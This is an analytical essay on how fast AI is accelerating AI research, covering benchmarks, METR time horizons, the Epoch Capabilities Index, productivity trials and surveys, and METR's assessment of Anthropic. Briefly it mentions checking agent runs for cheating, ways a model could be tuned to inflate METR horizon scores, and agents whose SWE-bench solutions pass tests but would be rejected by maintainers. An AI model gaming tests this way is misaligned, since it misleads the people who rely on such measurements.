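- **PaperBench**, from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce the results of 20 published papers without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped break each one down into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and a language model checks which of them the agent has met.

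These tests were hard when they appeared. In 2024, the best agent on MLE-bench scored high enough for a medal in about 17% of the contests. On RE-Bench, agents scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but experts scored twice as high as agents when both had 32 hours. In 2025, the best agent on PaperBench met about 21% of the requirements.

Such scores are now out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it. These benchmarks saturate partly because their tasks stay fixed while models improve, and partly because an automatic score can also serve as a training signal. Companies can train models on thousands of similar problems, and solutions to the original ones spread across the web.

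Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. Most predicted that solving the engineering benchmarks of the time, which have since been solved, would significantly speed up their work. They also expected machines to take over engineering before they took over coming up with ideas, and this second prediction has held up well so far.

Newer benchmarks are closer to real research. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model through the later stages of training. In MLS-Bench, the agent must devise a better method for an existing system, and its result is compared with experts' work. Both benchmarks still use scores that a program can compute.

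*Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on 15 open scientific problems, each based on a published paper with its code and data. Since nobody knows the answers, scientists wrote down in advance what would count as success. A second set of questions checks for conduct that would make any result untrustworthy. An AI judge answers both sets of questions, so the results depend on how well it applies the scientists' standards.

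Some developers have used ordinary peer review instead. In 2025, reviewers for a conference workshop assessed three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the acceptance of a machine-written paper is weak evidence of research ability because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Machines can also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many of them. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the others.

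### Checkable and open-ended work

Machines have come furthest where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with many of the proofs also written in a formal version that a program can verify step by step. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

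This makes it hard to argue that machines can't have original ideas. A model searching for a proof can try a thousand strange ideas, and a checker will reject every one that fails. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also try many ideas, but they had no reliable way to tell which to keep.

Checking takes work even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. AI research could face a similar burden as agents produce more candidate improvements, few of which will come with a formal proof.

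Solving a famous conjecture also skips a large part of research, because mathematicians have already chosen the question, stated it exactly and agreed that it matters. An AI researcher who wants models to learn from fewer examples has to decide what to test, which experiment would be convincing, and when to give up.

Still, an experiment can usually show whether a new training method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability. A convincing experiment may be expensive, though, and researchers with good judgement need fewer of them.

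### Is judgement a lasting barrier?

The shadow evaluations give some reason to think that judgement could improve quickly. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, including hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. If AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, companies could use their verdicts as a training signal, much as they use answer checkers in mathematics.

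But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the human graders both times. The result therefore can't show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. The AI reviewers also listed the fatal faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and carrying on. Both gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside reviewing tool that was much more lenient than the others.

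Training on AI reviewers' verdicts could produce papers that score higher with those reviewers without being better. A useful first step would be to give AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and check whether their rankings match those of experts.

A company could also use its past experiments to train a model to judge which ideas to scale up. Suppose it has records of 1,000 ideas that it tried first on a small model and then on a larger one. It could give the model being trained only the small-model results, have it predict which ideas worked at the larger size, and check the predictions automatically. This would cover only part of the judgement needed, because the records would include only ideas that someone had thought worth trying.

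Several of the agents' failures also look fixable with better training, including stopping after five hours of a six-day project, leaving most of a budget unspent and ignoring a page limit. Training agents to choose questions that will still matter in two years is harder, because the feedback takes two years to arrive.

Judgement looks more like the slowest skill to improve than a permanent barrier. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from models that companies have since replaced. If agents began to pass shadow evaluations across a few dozen varied papers, that would be a clear sign that judgement was becoming less of a barrier.

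AI progress may speed up well before machines can invent anything new in machine learning. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can make large gains without that ability. It lists work that would shorten the cycle from idea to result, such as turning instructions into code, learning what a particular researcher wants, checking for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data and warning researchers when an experiment goes wrong. Agents already do some of this work well.

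The title is an overstatement, though. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A ten-week project might involve eight weeks of coding and experiments and two weeks of judgement. Agents that did the coding and experiments ten times faster would cut the project to 2.8 weeks. Judgement would then take up about 70% of the time, up from 20%, and speeding up the agents further would save less than one more week.

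## How fast are machine abilities advancing?

Analysts mainly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how fast machines are improving. Both show rapid progress, but it is much harder to tell whether that progress is speeding up, and why.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, explains the procedure:

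1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If there is no reliable timing, METR uses an estimate.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.
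4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each length once.

| Task length | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
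| Chance on a curve that fits well | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

On this curve, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish much faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

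Time horizons can be far shorter in other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main developers, notes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

### The trend so far

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% range of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

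| Model | Released or announced | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

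The first four rows are estimates from January, before METR corrected an error in its fitting in March, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. The growth is still far larger than the correction or the ranges.

The pace has also surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

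### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR has human timings for five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

With so few long tasks, one success can change the result a lot. Suppose five 16-hour tasks determine the curve's position, and its slope is the same as in the example above. An agent that solves three of the five has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that solves four has a horizon of 64 hours.

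According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR originally estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's estimated horizon by training it on a few such contests, without making it much more useful.

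The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the growth rate, and Kwa acknowledges that such an error could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

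Very long horizons are also hard to define. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Unlike METR's tasks, projects that take people months usually involve colleagues and managers. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a machine with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback an employee would get.

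### How the ECI combines different tests

Individual benchmarks saturate, so no single one can be used to compare models released several years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines over three dozen benchmarks, linking them through models scored on more than one. It includes only models with at least four scores.

The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose that on two benchmarks, each extra point of ability raises the log-odds of a right answer by 0.1. If a model scores 73% on one and 27% on the other, the second is about 20 points harder. A new model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark is then about 20 points ahead of an old model that scores 50% on the easier one, even though the two never took the same test.

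Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch in October 2025, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Differences of a point or two between models mean little because the scores are imprecise. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, for example, has a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8.

Epoch AI found that the highest score rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, by 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate for models released since 2023. The earlier rate was 6 points a year, for models that didn't write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

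Epoch AI's data stop at 1 September 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Extended to mid-November, the trend line reaches about 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174 for a new record. A score above that range would be good evidence that progress had moved above the old trend. Fable 5 set the last record in the data in June. By mid-August no newer model had beaten that record and the trend line was two points above it, but a gap of that size is within the normal scatter.

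### Fast, steady or speeding up?

People often confuse three claims: that abilities are rising fast, that they are rising exponentially at a constant rate, and that the rate itself is rising. Here are three imaginary machines whose horizons all start at one hour.

| Growth in horizon | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 hours every six months | 4 hours | 7 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |
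| Doubles every six months | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Multiplies by 1.5, then 2, 3 and 4 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 36 hours |

All three machines improve fast, but only the third accelerates in the relevant sense. It still has the shortest horizon after a year. The second machine's progress would appear as a straight line on the ECI, which behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon.

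Only a rising rate of progress is directly relevant to self-sustaining acceleration. Companies could produce a constant rate without AI's help by adding chips and staff at a steady pace. But a constant rate doesn't rule out feedback, because AI's help might be just enough to make up for discoveries getting harder.

A rising rate can come from feedback, but it can also come from faster growth in computing power, a new training method, or tuning models to the tests. Tuning can be hard to spot from scores alone. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench's programming tests.

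### The step up in 2024

The rate of progress has risen at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later results, as Lenski and colleagues had done with bacteria.

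Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several continuously accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

A new training method would produce a single step followed by steady progress. Reasoning models arrived as companies were expanding reinforcement learning, which works best on problems with checkable answers. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in training, though a shortage of older data also makes a change harder to detect.

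The step may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026.

### The jump in spring 2026

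Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's internal version of the ECI, the gain over that period seemed equal to roughly six months of earlier progress. A single model can't establish a new trend, although many posts on the forum soon extrapolated from this one. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the faster trend.

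Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- **Chance or catching up.** Anthropic had lagged behind on the public index and may simply have caught up.
- **A one-off increase in computing.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months.
- **General skills.** Models may be learning to plan and correct their own errors, which would help with tasks of every length. The acceleration would then continue.
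- **Feedback.** AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Feedback seemed too weak to him, because he thought the best estimate was that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That estimate was for Mythos itself, but the researchers who built Mythos had only weaker models to help them. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

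Todd also named results that would help settle whether the jump was real. If it was, Mythos should have had an 80% horizon of around six hours, but METR measured about three. The next big releases should also have been above the trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, when the trend line was at 160.1, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the line was at 162.0. Both scores were ordinary for the existing trend. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Opus 4.7 returned to the old line nine days after Mythos. A temporary jump explains these results better than an accelerating feedback loop, though a loop might first appear in unreleased models.

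The episode also shows that converting one measure into another is risky. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the internal index to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Mythos, well above the top of METR's range, which was 55 hours.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Tuning a model to a test can raise its score more easily than it can produce new discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records from security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not AI was involved.

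Progress in **security** sped up sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Microsoft's total was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. Many of the extra flaws were minor, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly.

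**Mathematics** sped up somewhat. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to a large public archive of papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more progress, so Cunningham and Rush also checked lists of open problems mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI had helped solve three of these in 2026, which they called weak evidence. Much stronger evidence came with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October and, in November, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on several of those lists.

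Progress in **algorithms** did not clearly accelerate in any of seven records. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained rating points at a steady rate of about 50 a year since 2013. AI cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, but progress on them lags behind progress in finding security flaws. This is puzzling because a program can check a speed record at least as easily as a security flaw. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, that AI may be better suited to that work, or that vulnerability data may be better. AI companies may also be keeping their algorithms secret.

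AI companies may be keeping methods of training language models secret. Anthropic has also limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier language models, so outsiders can't use its full ability for that work. But secrecy doesn't explain the lack of acceleration in the chess program, because AI companies have little reason to hide improvements to it. The public record is therefore decent evidence against a general acceleration in algorithmic progress up to August 2026, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the companies.

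### What a trend line can't show

A change in the doubling time may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models went through this easier range between 2023 and 2025, when the horizon began to grow faster. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ECI also began to grow faster and it doesn't use human times.

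The unit could cause a similar illusion at the top of the scale. If steadily improving models became able to do tasks of any length, their horizons would shoot up to infinity without any acceleration in the underlying ability. Todd reports that many people expect something like this, because the skills needed for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months. A commenter on Todd's essay disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can handle a feature lasting weeks can't automatically lead a project lasting years.

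Nobody knows at what horizon self-improvement would begin. On METR's original trend, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, it would get there in mid-2027 if it doubled every 131 days, or in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. But we can't tell from these dates how much faster AI research would then go. Kwa explains that working this out would require records of how long researchers spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work. Forecasts are also very sensitive to how sharply the trend bends. In one model Kwa describes, changing a single assumption about the bend moves the forecast arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

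METR has begun to measure more of what research requires. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

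## How much is AI already speeding up the companies that build it?

Test scores measure what a model can do by itself, not how much faster a company improves its models when its staff use AI. Published figures for the effect of AI help range from 19% slower to 12 times faster. Some of that spread reflects better models, since the lowest figure comes from early 2025 and the highest from October 2026. Much of the rest is because the figures measure different things.

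### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about 8 times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had in 2024. In a note, Kwa (2026) worked out what this increase might mean for research.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and discussing results. If AI speeds up only the coding, each extra piece of code adds less to output than the last. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, accounts for this by raising the increase in each kind of work to the power of its share of the time. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher.

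Research also needs computing power for experiments, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing a weight of 0.45, as suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and computing stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Finally, models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If better software and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and only software now improves 1.8 times as fast, models improve about 1.4 times as fast.

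| Quantity | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Research as a whole | 1.8 times |
| Progress of the models | 1.4 times |

The figures shrink at each step because AI speeds up only one of the things that the next quantity depends on.

Kwa shows that the step from 8 to 2.8 doesn't depend heavily on the formula, because the amount of code people produce already reflects how they choose to spend their time.

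| Can extra code make up for less of the other work? | Implied coding speed | Time spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (1, the Cobb-Douglas case) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

In the first row, coding has become so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other work. In the last row, they spend nearly twice as much time coding as before, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce 8 times the code. In both rows, their total output is about three times the old level.

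More seriously, a line of code written in 2026 may be worth less than one written in 2024. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and people use it to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If Anthropic's code is nearly twice as wordy as before and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to about 2. Kwa's central figure is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

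### Trials and surveys of developers

The best way to measure how AI affects a person's work is a randomised trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to the developers' inexperience with AI. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured is a reason to be careful with every later figure that rests on people's own estimates.

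METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but Kwa says developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer measure AI's effect with a randomised trial. Such a trial requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and they may hold back the tasks where they would miss it most. For example, if AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that includes only the rest will show no speedup.

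The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become useful to them. It isn't strong evidence, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

Because trials were so difficult, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

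AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value, because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week uses AI to finish the usual work in 30 hours. The researcher spends the other ten on data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand but are worth only as much as five hours of the usual work. The whole week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher is working 3.25 times as fast, but the value of that work has risen by only 12.5%.

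Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is well above the trial's result from about that date, although the trial covered different people and tasks.

METR had other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two measures. It could see the public results of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

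### What Anthropic reported in June

*When AI builds itself* gave outsiders their first detailed look at these quantities inside a leading company. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share doesn't show that work is going faster, because Claude could be writing 80% of the same amount of code. The amount of code per engineer is more informative. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, and later rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times.

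Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity without accounting for quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June.

The essay also has evidence about what Claude does with the code. The training-speed test, in which the speedup rose from 3 to 52 times, had a fixed goal and a clear score. Two other results are closer to research.

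In one experiment, agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

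The other result concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Newer models therefore did better than older ones on the same moments, but this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

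In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the model was as useful as speeding up everything every employee does fourfold, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. The post called this very unlikely.

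Anthropic's other statements at the time also fit poorly with a fourfold gain. On Greenblatt's weights, researchers who are four times as productive would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or research at Anthropic depends even more on computing than those weights imply. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the poll result.

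In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's earlier staff surveys, one of which had fewer than 20 respondents. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures all measure inputs to research. METR next tried to measure research output by asking how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any change was due to AI. It published the results on 5 November 2026.

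The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

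The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
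| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing those assumptions produces the range in the second row, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

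METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend could explain the results from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much less convincing.

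METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, on the simplest reading models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

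That 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the right figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher said colleagues now try far more ideas, each of which used to take a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

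METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early results suggesting that this might come soon. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant even given the limits on what METR could see.

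Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

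### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument runs in the opposite direction to Kwa's, from the models back to the people:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mainly because of AI.
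2. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Training compute has not sped up, so software must have more than doubled its pace. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve 3 times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
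3. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need more help than they did at the start just to maintain it. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times.

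Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teammates get in one another's way. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speedup no matter how many people it hired.

The steps are reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the first number. The table below leaves out step 4 and assumes that software and training compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

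| Pace of model progress | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by the first row or the last, so its findings are compatible with any gain from 2.6-fold to 25-fold. Kwa's much lower estimate, which is based on code written a few months earlier, fits the upper rows.

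Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement adds only a little support, because the polls were informal and developers have greatly overestimated such gains before.

Cotra then reasons that better models should speed researchers up further, so the next models would arrive sooner. In what Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation", this keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold gain doesn't establish that the speedup will compound. That depends on the elasticity condition, and step 4 works against compounding because a growing part of AI's help goes into offsetting the loss of easy discoveries.

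### How far to trust the doubling

Since so much of the evidence is missing, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. Its finances and methods were independent of Anthropic's, and it could disclose where redactions had affected its conclusions. It had also criticised the company before, finding the evidence in the February report inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence is more persuasive because it changed the minds of people who examined it.

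However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic had also offered one team member a job during earlier talks. The member turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Team members did not all agree about the doubling.

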